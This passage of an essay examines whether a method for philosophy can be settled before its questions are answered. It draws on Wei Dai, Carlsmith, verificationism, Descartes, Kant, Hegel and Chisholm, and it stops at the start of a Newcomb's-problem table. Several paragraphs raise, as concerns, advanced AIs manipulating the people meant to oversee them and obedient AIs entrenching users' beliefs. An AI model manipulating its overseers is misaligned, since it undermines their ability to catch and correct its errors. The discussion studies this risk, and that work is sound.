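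The commenter's optimism depended on people being appropriately careful. Dai asked how likely that was when the equivalent of three people, by what he called a generous estimate, were working full-time on metaphilosophy or related questions about AI risk. He thought that unless this changed, humanity would need to be lucky enough for the basin to be thick in every direction.

### More than one basin

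A process can correct itself perfectly and still reach different answers depending on where it starts. Newton's method for finding a square root of 1 replaces a guess *x* with the average of *x* and 1/*x*. From 0.1 it runs 5.05, 2.62, 1.50, 1.08, 1.00. From −0.1, which is close by, it runs through the same numbers with minus signs and converges on −1. Anyone watching either sequence settle would be reassured, but if only the positive root will do, the second has reached the wrong answer.

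Philosophical reflection might behave like this. Careful reasoning may make a person's beliefs consistent without correcting their starting points. Bentham's Bulldog considers whether the ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, with each moving further along their own path as their skill grows. He does not find this obvious, and argues that consistency alone does not easily explain how people know as much philosophy as they do. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, he also discussed how moral reasoning could settle on something mediocre if people select against conclusions that strike them as weird. Everyone involved would think they were correcting mistakes.

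Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects some of this variety. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) treats philosophy as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as when they ask whether their existing moral practices permit medical experiments on pigs. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend those practices, and notes that different people might do it differently even after reflection. They may want an AI to do it their own way, which they cannot yet describe. One reader replied that the range of human-like philosophies could be very large, since humans also produced the worldview of the Aztecs.

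AI could complicate this further. Another commenter on Dai's later post imagined an AI that learns from human corrections while the humans grow up in a society it helped to build. Each would shape the other, and the commenter thought it would be astonishing if only one stable outcome were possible after several generations. People might approve of every step and still end up somewhere we would find appalling, such as a population content to have electrodes stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. A different reader thought the end points might differ only slightly and all be fine.

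Dai's basin argument requires something like the relaxed reader's view, or else a reason to think that humans are in the right basin, not just in some basin. Showing that good reasoning sustains itself is not enough, because bad reasoning might sustain itself too. If there are several basins, choosing between them looks a lot like an object-level question, and the method would no longer save people from answering it. Whether any one method counts as correct is a separate problem.

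### Status and loyalty

Dai himself gives one of the best reasons to doubt that humans start in the right place. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), he worried that AI researchers imagine people as suspecting they are confused about morality and wanting to reason their way out. He thought this describes only moral philosophers and a small fraction of other people. For the rest, he turned to *The Status Game* by the journalist Will Storr, which describes morality as a game in which people earn standing by displaying the virtues of their group. Storr's examples include Marie Stopes, the British campaigner for birth control, who believed in preventing people she considered unfit from having children.

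If Storr is right, reflection may not reduce error for most people, because the arguments that win are those that raise the speaker's standing. Dai described how an obedient AI could make this worse. Someone might ask the AI to help them become a better person, and might think that this includes becoming more certain of their current beliefs. By complying, the AI would weaken the process that was supposed to correct those beliefs.

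The evidence for Storr's account is uneven. He cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. But living donors usually give to relatives or friends, who would almost certainly know about it, so the figure probably shows little about status. In another discussion, a reader complained that Dai and others use "status" as a magic word that can explain anything. That criticism seems fair, but even someone who doesn't accept the whole theory can notice that people often hold on to moral views their friends share.

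One commenter on *Morality is Scary* argued that moral philosophers also play a status game, in a group that rewards different things, and Dai agreed. A group that gives standing to people who find errors can still reason well, even if its members' motives are selfish. But good philosophy then depends on a particular social arrangement, and Dai feared that AI could disrupt it once everyone has an AI adviser to help them play the game.

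The same commenter thought that people's real values are largely genetic, and that status games determine only the values they pretend to have. If so, people may disagree less than they seem to, and an AI could broker a bargain between them without waiting for them to agree. When Dai asked for evidence, the commenter mostly pointed to theories of signalling and self-deception.

Some people may be outside the basin for other reasons. Althaus suggests in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that malevolence and ideological fanaticism could survive even an idealised process of reflection. A fanatic may treat listening to the other side as a betrayal, so the correction never starts. A malevolent person could reason flawlessly and still want other people to suffer, so a good method alone would not help.

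### Does history look like convergence?

There is some evidence that philosophers correct their mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog points out that serious philosophers once believed logical positivism, which held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or open to empirical test. Philosophers today plausibly know that it is false. One objection was that the principle itself is neither true by definition nor open to empirical test, so it is meaningless by its own standard. Philosophers used their general standards of argument to reject a bad rule about method, as Dai's guess predicts.

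Other disputes about method have lasted much longer. In India, Buddhist philosophers following Dignāga accepted only perception and inference as sources of knowledge, while the Nyāya school also accepted reliable testimony and comparison. The two sides argued for about five centuries under broadly shared rules of debate without reaching agreement. Dai makes the related point that modern philosophers can read the same literature on a problem and come to very different conclusions.

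Moral opinion seems to have converged more than philosophical theory has. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the spread of liberal values across many societies is a sign that people are discovering moral truths. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, compares this with clothing, which became simpler in many places although nobody thinks plain clothes are objectively correct. One speaker suggests that ornate clothes stopped signalling wealth once the middle class could afford them. The other replies that growing wealth could explain the change in morals too, an idea the economist Robin Hanson had proposed in response to Huemer.

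To separate these explanations, we would need societies that grew rich without much argument about ethics, or that argued a great deal while staying poor. There are few clear historical cases of either. The wealth explanation is also compatible with some real progress, since richer people have more time to think. Still, societies that became rich at roughly the same time and copied one another are not independent starting points, so their agreement is weak evidence of a wide basin. Carlsmith adds that reaching a consensus on ethics does not settle whether the consensus is right.

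### How close is close enough?

How accurate a method must be depends on what people plan to do with it. Carlsmith thinks people should not build AIs to reflect without limit and then rule the world according to their conclusions. For AIs that follow instructions, he argues, the starting concepts and the way of extending them only need to produce safe behaviour in the situations that arise. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and an AI with a somewhat alien idea of honesty might be too. On his view, people need to handle the next few steps well, but they don't need to know all the later ones in advance.

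His main exception is manipulation. Many advanced AIs will be able to manipulate the people they work with, sometimes in ways those people cannot understand. Telling manipulation from legitimate persuasion in such cases takes subtle judgement, so an AI's concept of manipulation may have to be very close to ours. An error in this concept is also unusually damaging, because it affects the people who are supposed to notice the other errors. In the toy model, it would raise the new error in every later round.

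Dai welcomed Carlsmith's essay but thought it understated the difficulties. He asked what would happen if AIs surpassed humans at most things while lagging in philosophy, by which point it might be too late to stop. He later saw a narrow way out, in which the AIs themselves realise they are bad at philosophy and understand what that implies for strategy. He expected AIs to lack this strategic competence by default, though he thought that might be somewhat easier to fix than their weakness in philosophy.

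Starting in the wrong place also does less harm if people keep their decisions reversible. A commenter on Dai's later post argued that distorted human values are an existential problem only if something locks them in. Dai answered that an AI that defers to its overseers could still lock in their mistakes if the overseers have bad preferences about how their own values should change. In 2026 he discussed with Forethought whether a good future requires philosophical convergence or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions that let people with different views live together would make it less important for everyone to start in the same basin, but somebody would still have to decide what those institutions must forbid.

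## Have attempts to settle the method first succeeded before?

Dai also argues from history. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he reasoned that because philosophy is so slow, people should use it to find faster ways of handling whole classes of problems. He thought this is "exactly what happened historically" with science, logic and decision theory, and by his reasoning metaphilosophy would be next.

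People have found some very good methods, but it is less clear whether they found them before they had many of the answers. Philosophers who looked for a method for philosophy itself have had much less success.

### Logic, computation and probability

In 1879 the German mathematician Gottlob Frege published a system of logic that could express almost any mathematical argument. The older logic, which went back to Aristotle, dealt well with sentences such as "all Greeks are mortal" but badly with sentences that mix "every" and "some". "Every number has a larger number" is true, while "some number is at least as large as every number" is false. In modern notation, they are

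∀*x* ∃*y* (*y* > *x*) and ∃*y* ∀*x* (*y* ≥ *x*),

where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The order of the symbols shows which claim someone is making, and fixed rules determine what follows from it. This lets people check a proof without understanding its subject, and computers can do the same.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that a standard set of rules of inference is enough to derive everything that follows from given premises, provided the sentences generalise only about objects, not their properties. In 1931 he proved that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list can settle every question in arithmetic. Modern logic is therefore a nearly finished theory of inference but not a finished theory of mathematics.

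Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic alone. In 1902 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his axioms led to a contradiction. They implied that there is a set of all the sets that do not contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it did not. Frege accepted this immediately, although it undermined years of his work.

Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computation is probably Dai's best example. People had followed calculating procedures for thousands of years without an exact definition of a procedure, and it was not obvious how to find one. Turing described a person calculating by rule as looking at a symbol, perhaps replacing it, moving to a neighbouring symbol and entering one of a limited number of states of mind. He defined a machine that does only these things and argued that it can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically. Nobody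 can prove this, because the everyday idea of a procedure is not exact. But Church had already proposed a quite different definition, and Turing showed that both cover the same calculations, as does every serious alternative proposed since. With an exact definition, mathematicians could prove that some problems have no general method of solution. Turing also described a single machine that can imitate any other, which is the principle of the programmable computer.

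Probability began with practical questions. In 1654 Fermat and another French mathematician, Blaise Pascal, exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Suppose two players have each put in 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and they have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one. Pascal reasoned that if the leader won the next round, he would have all 64 coins, and if he lost, the players would be level and each could claim 32. So the leader is sure of 32 and has an even chance of the other 32, which makes his share 48. Fermat imagined that they played two more rounds, even if the first of these decided the game. The leader would win the game in three of the four equally likely results, and three-quarters of 64 is also 48.

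In 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov based probability theory on a few axioms. Probabilities are never negative, and the probability that some outcome occurs is 1. The probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite sequence of them. From these axioms, mathematicians could prove exact results about endless series of trials and about continuous processes, such as the path of a drifting particle. The axioms do not settle what a probability is or which probabilities to start from. Some people understand probability as a long-run frequency and others as a degree of belief, and both groups can use nearly the same mathematics.

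### Learning and choosing

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general answer to the question of where to start. Solomonoff induction makes predictions with the universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the observations so far are a string *x* of zeros and ones. Let *M*(*x*) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*. The predicted probability that the next digit is 1 is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1.

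Solomonoff also proved a strong guarantee for this idealised account of learning from evidence. Suppose the digits come from a process whose probabilities a program of *K* bits can calculate. The expected total of the squared prediction errors, over the whole endless sequence, is then at most about 0.35*K*. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that total is at most 347, so the expected average squared error over a million observations is less than 0.0004. The predictor works without being told in advance which process it is observing.

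The universal prior also depends on the choice of programming language. Suppose hypothesis *A* takes 10 bits to write in one language and hypothesis *B* takes 30. *A* then starts with 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much weight as *B*. In another language the lengths could be reversed. If *A* and *B* predict different observations, enough evidence will outweigh the difference in starting weight. If they predict the same observations, the evidence multiplies both weights equally, so their ratio never changes.

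Many rival philosophical views predict the same observations. The philosopher A. J. Ayer gave an example in his introduction to the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959). Realists think that the things we perceive exist outside anyone's mind and idealists deny it, but both views are consistent with everything that anyone could experience. An ideal Solomonoff reasoner's choice between them would depend on which programming language we had used to encode them.

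Expected utility theory is in a similar position. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should value a gamble by the average usefulness of its outcomes rather than by the average amount of money. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supported this by proving that people act as if they were maximising expected utility if their preferences between gambles meet four conditions. The conditions are that people can compare any two gambles, that their preferences never go round in a circle, that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which they prefer. The theorem became a foundation of game theory and much of economics.

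In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a challenge to the last condition. Many people would rather have a certain $1 million than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. Let *u* be the utility of each amount in millions, with *u*(0) = 0. The first preference requires 0.11*u*(1) to be greater than 0.10*u*(5), and the second requires it to be smaller. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, made these choices himself and concluded that he had made a mistake, while Allais thought the theory was mistaken. No calculation can show which of them was right, whereas Russell's contradiction proved that Frege's system was inconsistent.

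### Science without a theory of science

The philosophy of science fits Dai's claim poorly. Schuster (1993), in *Whatever Should We Do With Cartesian Method?*, argues that no doctrine of method has ever guided scientific practice in the way its supporters describe. He quotes the historian Alexandre Koyré: "No science has ever started with a treatise on method". He also draws on Thomas Kuhn, who thought each mature science has its own concepts, instruments and standards, which newcomers learn by working through solved problems. On this view, there was never a single scientific method for philosophers to discover.

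Randomized experiments may be a partial example of success. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher, who worked on farm experiments, argued for assigning treatments to plots of land at random. Medical researchers later did the same with patients, and the technique has prevented many errors across many sciences. It is a general method, and people found it by thinking about method. But Fisher was already working with experiments, and he found one technique rather than a theory of science.

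A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* thought that people can formalise mathematics and science, make faster progress in them and make AI better at them because they understand these subjects better than philosophy. The history of calculus suggests that progress can come before such understanding. Mathematicians used calculus for more than a century before anyone gave an exact account of the limits it relies on. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley complained that its reasoning made no sense, and he was largely right, but people kept using it because it gave correct answers. French astronomers used it to predict the 1759 return of Halley's comet to within about a month. The exact account made later mathematics more reliable and opened up new areas of it.

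### Descartes, Leibniz, Kant and Husserl

René Descartes wanted rules so reliable that a person who followed them exactly "will never take what is false to be true" and would gradually come to understand everything within human capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method* (2020), he planned 36 rules but stopped after 21. The rules he wrote for particular kinds of problem cover only those where all the conditions for a solution are known, mainly in arithmetic and geometry. He never wrote the last 12, for problems with unknown conditions, which arise mostly in natural philosophy and metaphysics.

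In his *Discourse on Method* of 1637, Descartes reduced the method to four rules: accept only what is evident, divide each problem into parts, go from the simplest matters to the most complex, and review everything to make sure nothing is missing. By then he thought that the method consisted more in practice than in theory. His best worked example was finding the shape of a lens that brings parallel rays of light to a point. He traced this problem back to the law of how light bends, then to how light passes through a transparent body, and finally to what a natural power is. The investigator would answer the last question first, then work back to the lens. As Schuster points out, Descartes described only how someone could have found the law this way, and did not claim to have done so himself.

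The first rule is the weak point, because people can find false things evident. Descartes concluded that a small moving body can never push a larger one that is at rest, however fast it moves. Anyone can test this with two balls. Descartes replied that real bodies never collide in isolation from the matter around them, but physicists soon adopted better laws of collision, which came from experiment and mathematics rather than from applying his rules more carefully.

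Gottfried Leibniz complained that Descartes's rules were so vague that people needed another method to follow them. He meant to supply that method. Couturat (2016), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, describes his plan for a "general science", which would prove known truths as rigorously as geometry does and discover new ones by an almost infallible method. It would break every concept down into simple ones, an "alphabet of human thoughts". A statement is true if its predicate is among the components of its subject. Leibniz experimented with representing concepts as numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", defined as rational animal, is 6, and every human is an animal because 2 divides 6. He hoped that people who disagreed would one day be able to sit down and calculate who was right.

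Leibniz scaled back the plan over the years and never produced the alphabet. He accepted that breaking down a concept might never end, but rightly pointed out that a partial breakdown is often enough to prove a particular statement. But someone would still have to decide which ideas are the components of justice or knowledge, and that is what philosophers disagree about. The calculating part of the plan was more successful. Frege saw his notation as a step towards it, and proof-checking software now does for mathematics roughly what Leibniz wanted for every subject.

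Immanuel Kant called his *Critique of Pure Reason* a treatise on method. In the 1781 preface, he wrote that he had solved every problem in metaphysics or at least provided the key to solving it. He argued that the human mind imposes space, time and concepts such as cause on everything it experiences, so people can know some things about the world in advance, including that its geometry is Euclidean. But he thought they could not settle questions beyond all possible experience, such as whether the world had a beginning in time.

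This did not end the disputes. Within about thirty years Johann Fichte, Friedrich Schelling and Georg Hegel had built new systems of metaphysics, and Hegel rejected the idea that we should examine our ability to know before using it. Later, the theory of relativity showed that Euclid's geometry is false of physical space, which the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists in the 1920s and 1930s, took as a refutation of Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* notes that Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher allied with the group, tried in 1920 to save a weaker version of Kant's view. In his version, a scientific theory presupposes certain principles, but they change when the theory does. This is a reasonable account of how physics works, but Kant had promised principles that would never need to change.

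In "Philosophy as Rigorous Science" (1911), Edmund Husserl argued that philosophy was not yet a science at all. He wanted to make it one by founding it on phenomenology, the careful description of experience with all assumptions about the outside world set aside. Many of his early students rejected the idealism he adopted in 1913, and Martin Heidegger, his best-known assistant, took phenomenology in a direction that Husserl disliked. In a note from 1935, Husserl wrote that the dream of philosophy as a rigorous science was over, although he may have been describing other people's opinion. When two careful observers described the same kind of experience differently, no third person could check which description was correct.

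### The verification criterion

The most exact attempt to settle the method of philosophy came from the Vienna Circle, the original logical positivists. They held that a meaningful sentence must be a matter of definition or open to empirical test. This rule would have removed the need to answer questions such as whether realism or idealism is correct, because no observation could bear on them. Ayer recalled that the Circle believed it had succeeded where Kant had failed.

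The difficulty was to say exactly how a meaningful sentence must be related to observation. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of university lecture notes, reviews the attempts in order. The strictest proposal was that a meaningful sentence must follow logically from a finite list of observations. "Arsenic is poisonous" fails this test, as does every other law of science, because no finite number of observations proves a general law. A second proposal was that a finite list of observations must be able to refute the sentence. "There is at least one unicorn" fails that test, because no finite search rules out a unicorn somewhere else.

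Accepting sentences that pass either test still excludes "every substance has a solvent". Observers cannot prove it without checking every substance, and cannot refute it without trying every possible solvent on at least one. The sentence mixes "every" and "some" in a way that Frege's logic had made easy to analyse. The falsification test also let in too much. Carl Hempel, a philosopher from the Berlin branch of the movement, gave the example "All swans are white and the absolute is perfect". A single black swan refutes the whole sentence, so it passes the test despite its metaphysical half.

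In his 1936 book *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer proposed a looser test. A sentence is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply by themselves. The test counts laws and claims about invisible things such as electrons as meaningful, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin saw that it counts every other sentence as meaningful too. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" together imply that this is red, which the premise does not imply alone.

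Ayer's second edition, in 1946, allowed only extra premises that were true by definition or had passed the test independently. The logician Alonzo Church, the same one who had worked on computation, soon found a way round this. Take three observation sentences *p*, *q* and *r*, none of which implies another, and any sentence *s* at all. Let *C* be the sentence

(not-*p* and *q*) or (*r* and not-*s*).

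If *p* is true, the first half of *C* is false, so *C* and *p* together imply *r*. Since *p* alone does not imply *r*, *C* passes the test. If *s* is true, the second half of *C* is false, so *C* and *s* together imply *q*. If *C* alone does not imply *q*, then *s* passes, because *C* is already an acceptable premise. If *C* alone does imply *q*, then "*r* and not-*s*" must also imply *q*, because *C* is true whenever "*r* and not-*s*" is true. Since *r* alone does not imply *q*, not-*s* passes. So either "The Absolute is lazy" or its denial is meaningful by this test, and the same argument works for any other sentence.

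Hempel reviewed these failures in a 1950 paper reprinted in *Logical Positivism*. He thought that any such test for single sentences would be "too restrictive or too inclusive, or both". He suggested instead that a sentence is meaningful if it can be translated into a language built from logical words and words for observable properties. This raised a problem for ordinary scientific terms such as "temperature". For example, "the stone's temperature is 20 degrees" might be translated as "if a thermometer touches the stone, it reads 20". In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so a stone that no thermometer touches would have a temperature of 20 degrees, and also of 500. Hempel loosened the rules to allow for such terms and for the abstract terms of advanced theories. The following year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded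 that the loosened version also let in metaphysical sentences attached to a scientific theory.

Critics also charged that the criterion fails its own test. Its supporters could not defend it as an observation about how people use the word "meaningful", because people ordinarily call metaphysical sentences meaningful. Ludwig Wittgenstein accepted that his own similar statements were senseless and compared them to a ladder that readers throw away after climbing it. Ayer objected that a sentence that states nothing cannot also be true.

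Hempel gave a better reply. He regarded the criterion as a proposal about how to use language, which can be more or less adequate but not true or false. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, also treated his criterion as a proposal. It was a rule for a scientific language, stated in a second language, so it does not have to satisfy itself. This seems to answer the charge of self-refutation, but it makes the criterion much weaker, because metaphysicians can decline a proposal. Ayer admitted that it does not follow from the criterion that metaphysical claims are neither true nor false "unless one makes it follow". Some philosophers still think that a version Carnap published in 1956 can work for specially constructed scientific languages. Even if they are right, that version would not tell us which philosophical questions in ordinary language are worth asking.

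Philosophers took only about fifteen years to establish verificationism's failures, and most accepted them. They could see these failures because its supporters had stated it exactly enough to test. Nobody has refuted Descartes's four rules, because it is hard to tell exactly what they require.

### Long practice and checkable results

The successful theories of method all came long after people had become good at the activity they describe.

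| Theory | Earlier practice | Years between | How people could check results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate logic, 1879 | Euclid's proofs, about 300 BC | about 2,180 | Go through the proof step by step |
| Computability, 1936 | Euclid's procedure for common divisors | about 2,230 | Carry out the procedure |
| Probability axioms, 1933 | Pascal and Fermat's letters, 1654 | 279 | Count the outcomes or play many games |
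| Solomonoff induction, 1964 | Newton's *Principia*, 1687 | 277 | See whether the predictions come true |
| Expected utility axioms, 1944 | Bernoulli's proposal, 1738 | 206 | Check choices for consistency, though not the axioms themselves |

The theories are also most complete where results are easiest to check. Hardly anyone disputes the rules of logic, but the axioms of expected utility are still controversial.

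Frege could check whether his rules reproduced thousands of proofs that mathematicians accepted. The science students Kuhn describes also learn from solved problems. Someone who proposed a method for philosophy would want a similar collection of accepted answers, but philosophy has few of them despite its long history of practice.

Philosophers do have some accepted refutations. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gave the example of knowledge, which many philosophers had taken to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In a similar case, a person reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The person's belief is true and there is a good reason for it, but most people would not call it knowledge. Most philosophers gave up the definition, but they have not agreed on a replacement. A method based on cases like this one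 and the refutation of the verification criterion might be good at finding mistakes but not much good at finding answers.

Philosophers can also partly check their results. If they write out an argument in full, they can use Frege's logic to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but they have no comparable way to check the premises themselves. There may be more ways to do so if Williamson is right that philosophy is much like the other sciences. But Descartes, Kant and Husserl all expected their methods to secure the starting points, and each ran into trouble there.

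This record is only moderately strong evidence against Dai. Five failures are not many, and four of the five projects made little or no use of modern logic. Kant and the positivists also wanted a method that would end disputes, whereas Dai would accept an understanding of philosophy as incomplete as our understanding of science. The long gaps may be partly due to a lack of the right tools. Turing's theory of computation came only 57 years after Frege supplied an exact logic. Subjects that find a settled method also tend to leave philosophy.

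The failed attempts were often useful in other ways. Frege took up part of Leibniz's plan and failed to derive arithmetic from logic, but his attempt gave us modern logic. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped for a procedure that would decide every mathematical question, and Turing defined computation to show that there is none. Judging by these cases, a failed attempt to solve metaphilosophy might produce something that nobody was looking for, as well as evidence that the problem is hard.

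## Can the method be found before some of the questions are answered?

People proved theorems, calculated and gambled long before anyone had a good theory of these activities, and they could check each new theory against results they already trusted. Likewise, people may have to answer some philosophical questions before they can tell whether a method for philosophy is good, because they may need to check its conclusions against answers they already know.

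If the method needs a few answers that philosophers can find fairly soon, they should find those and then look for the method. If it needs the answers that Dai hopes to get from the AI, his plan is circular.

### The exchange under Dai's post

In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, one reader doubted that moving to the meta level would make the problem simple enough for people to solve. The reader compared philosophers who cannot answer philosophical questions to someone who cannot understand mathematics and decides to work on metamathematics instead. Few people would expect much from that person, and the reader saw no reason to expect more from the philosophers.

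The comparison is fair about the skill a person needs, but less convincing about how much of the subject must already be settled. Gödel and Turing could prove theorems about mathematics because they were excellent mathematicians. But Gödel did not have to answer the famous open questions before he proved that no list of axioms could settle everything in arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, was open in 1931, and his proof did not depend on it. He needed skill and a large stock of accepted proofs. Philosophers have plenty of skill at argument, but few accepted answers.

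The same reader also described a circle, which they compared to passing a hot potato from one hand to the other. Suppose someone wants an AI to explain qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. To build a safe AI, they have to specify human values, which requires saying something about qualia. Their assumptions about qualia will then probably affect what the AI concludes.

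This circularity is hardest to avoid for builders who try to write down human values. The specification of how to reason in Dai's white-box AI need not include a theory of qualia, but it might have to include something close to one. For example, the builders would have to decide how the AI should treat people's reports that their experience has a quality no brain scan could convey. An AI that takes these reports as evidence of something beyond physics will probably reach a different conclusion from one that treats them as behaviour to explain.

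The commenter who brought up walking robots thought that people must know a lot about a problem before they can tell which computation would solve it. They were pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy before people had solved "a good number" of problems in decision theory, metaphysics and epistemology, but they did not think it was impossible and described how it might happen. A community of philosophers working at a high technical level would make large advances on many problems. They would notice a few "generators", devices that produce many of the solutions when translated from one area to another. A generator might convert a problem into one of several standard forms that people know how to solve. Finally, the philosophers would find reasons to believe that the generators also work on new problems, and the generators would then be a solution to metaphilosophy.

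A generator could look something like the Dutch book argument. Suppose someone is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it won't. They should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whatever the weather. Philosophers use this guaranteed loss to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. They have used the same device on preferences. Someone who prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* will pay a cent for each swap to something they prefer, and after three swaps they will have what they started with and three cents less.

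In another discussion, a reader suggested to Dai that philosophers mostly borrow rules of thumb from areas where the world corrects mistakes. Dai asked for examples and said this did not match his experience. He had come to decision theory through an interest in Bayesian probability and the universal prior, and he could not identify any lesson from a checkable field that had guided him, except perhaps a vague feeling that computer science was worth applying to philosophy. The reader then offered the Dutch book, which comes from real betting, and Socrates's habit of comparing virtue to health and strength. Even so, if generators exist, the people who use them may find them hard to name.

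The weakest step in the optimistic story is the last one, where philosophers find reasons to trust the generators on new problems. The problems people have solved so far are mostly those that turned out to have an exact form, such as the laws of probability. Devices that worked on them may not help us decide what makes a life worth living, and their past success would not reveal this. The Dutch book also detects only inconsistency, and a person could have perfectly consistent beliefs and preferences yet care only about counting blades of grass.

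Dai thought his position and the critic's were "pretty close", though he gave a little more weight to other routes. In one, people might understand a general class of problems before they understand its members. He also said that humans already do philosophy, only slowly. This is compatible with the critic's story, in which the people who discover the generators are doing philosophy slowly. Dai and the critic still disagreed about how much of the slow work has to come first.

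### Which answers a method might need

One commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* thought that we would have to understand consciousness, one of the hardest problems in philosophy, before we could find the method. They asked what had produced Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and suggested that he had used reasoning along with some kind of inward perception. In their view, formalising philosophy would require formalising thinking, which we cannot do without understanding consciousness, and we can only begin to understand consciousness by thinking about it informally.

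Turing's work is a reason to doubt that the questions must be answered first. His definition of computation refers to a calculating person's states of mind, but he needed to know only that they are limited in number and that each leads to a definite next step. He could leave consciousness out because a calculation consists of steps that other people can follow, as does a written argument. The parts of philosophy that aren't written down, such as noticing that a question is confused, may be harder to treat this way.

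Williamson's own view gives a more general reason to expect that a method depends on answers to some of the philosophical questions. *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* (Williamson 2025) argues that the epistemology of philosophy is just general epistemology applied to one more kind of inquiry. Explaining how philosophers can know things therefore requires a view about how people can know things at all, which is an object-level question.

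Williamson supports this with examples of theories that seem to defeat themselves. A sceptic who asserts that nobody knows anything can be asked "How do you know?" Williamson thinks this clever reply misses the more serious problem, that the sceptic's arguments would also rule out scientific and everyday knowledge. Verificationism has a similar fault. According to its general form, each sentence has one standard method of verification, which gives the sentence its meaning. But people can find out whether Jo is at home in many ways, and nothing in English makes one of them standard.

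These examples support Dai's case more than they weaken it. The facts that count against scepticism and verificationism are ordinary ones, such as that people often know whether Jo is at home. So people can test a method without first answering any disputed philosophical question. But many methods agree with common sense about Jo, and ordinary facts will not help us choose between them.

### Learning to swim

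Georg Hegel made the best-known version of this objection in the introduction to his *Encyclopedia, Vol. 1* (final edition 1830). He began by admitting that philosophy, unlike other sciences, cannot take for granted that its objects exist or that everyone already accepts its method. This might seem a good reason to settle the method first, as Kant had tried to do by examining what the human mind can know.

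Hegel thought Kant's plan to examine our ability to know before using it was impossible. We can inspect a chisel's edge without cutting anything, but to examine our ability to know, we have to come to know something about it, which already uses that ability. He compared the plan to the resolution of Scholasticus, a foolish character from old jokes, not to go into the water until he had learned to swim.

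The joke is less damaging to Dai than to Kant, because Dai wants to use philosophy to find out what philosophy is, and people have been doing philosophy for more than two thousand years. A swimming coach can likewise learn a lot by watching people swim, and can improve their technique without a complete theory of water.

Hegel's point counts against anyone who hopes to certify a method completely before applying it to a real question, including developers who want this assurance about an AI. They could test the AI on small questions before large ones, but they would have to decide the answers to the small ones themselves.

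Hegel also considered a compromise suggested by the philosopher Karl Reinhold, which was to start from provisional assumptions and work towards something more secure. Hegel replied that admitting an assumption is provisional does not make it any better. That is true at the start, but people can improve provisional assumptions by finding out where they go wrong. Hegel instead proposed a logic that would assume nothing at the outset and examine each concept in the course of using it. Most later philosophers were not convinced that he had managed this.

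### Starting from a method or from cases

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived an ancient form of the difficulty in a 1973 lecture, *The Problem of the Criterion*. He distinguished two questions: what do we know, and how can we decide whether we know something? It seems that we have to answer each before we can answer the other. In his example, we need a mark to sort good apples from bad ones. But to check that we have the right mark, we need some apples that we already know to be good.

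Chisholm described three responses. Methodists start with a general test and use it to decide what they know, as David Hume did when he recommended burning any book that contained neither mathematical reasoning nor reasoning from experience. Particularists start with cases of knowledge and look for a general test that fits them. Sceptics think nobody is entitled to start either way. Chisholm was a particularist because he thought a test chosen before any cases was arbitrary, and that Hume's would rule out many things people obviously know, including facts about physical objects and other people's minds. He admitted that he was assuming what the sceptic denied, but thought every response to the problem begged the question.

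In practice, philosophers mostly side with Chisholm. The Vienna Circle began as methodists, with a test for meaningful sentences. When the test excluded "arsenic is poisonous", they changed the test rather than conclude that the sentence was meaningless. The critic's story about generators is also particularist, because in it the community gathers solutions and then looks for what produced them.

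Particularism works well when people agree about the cases. Almost everyone agrees that they have hands and that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. People agree much less about insects, future generations and digital minds, and these are the subjects on which an AI might most need a method. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* raised a similar difficulty, asking whether we have to know which end we want before we can choose a way of making decisions, since different ways lead to different ends.

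### A worked example

Newcomb's problem is a good test of this worry because people can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about the method. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and 1,000 people play. Half take only the opaque box, and half take both.

| | Players who take one box | Players who take both |
|---|---|---|
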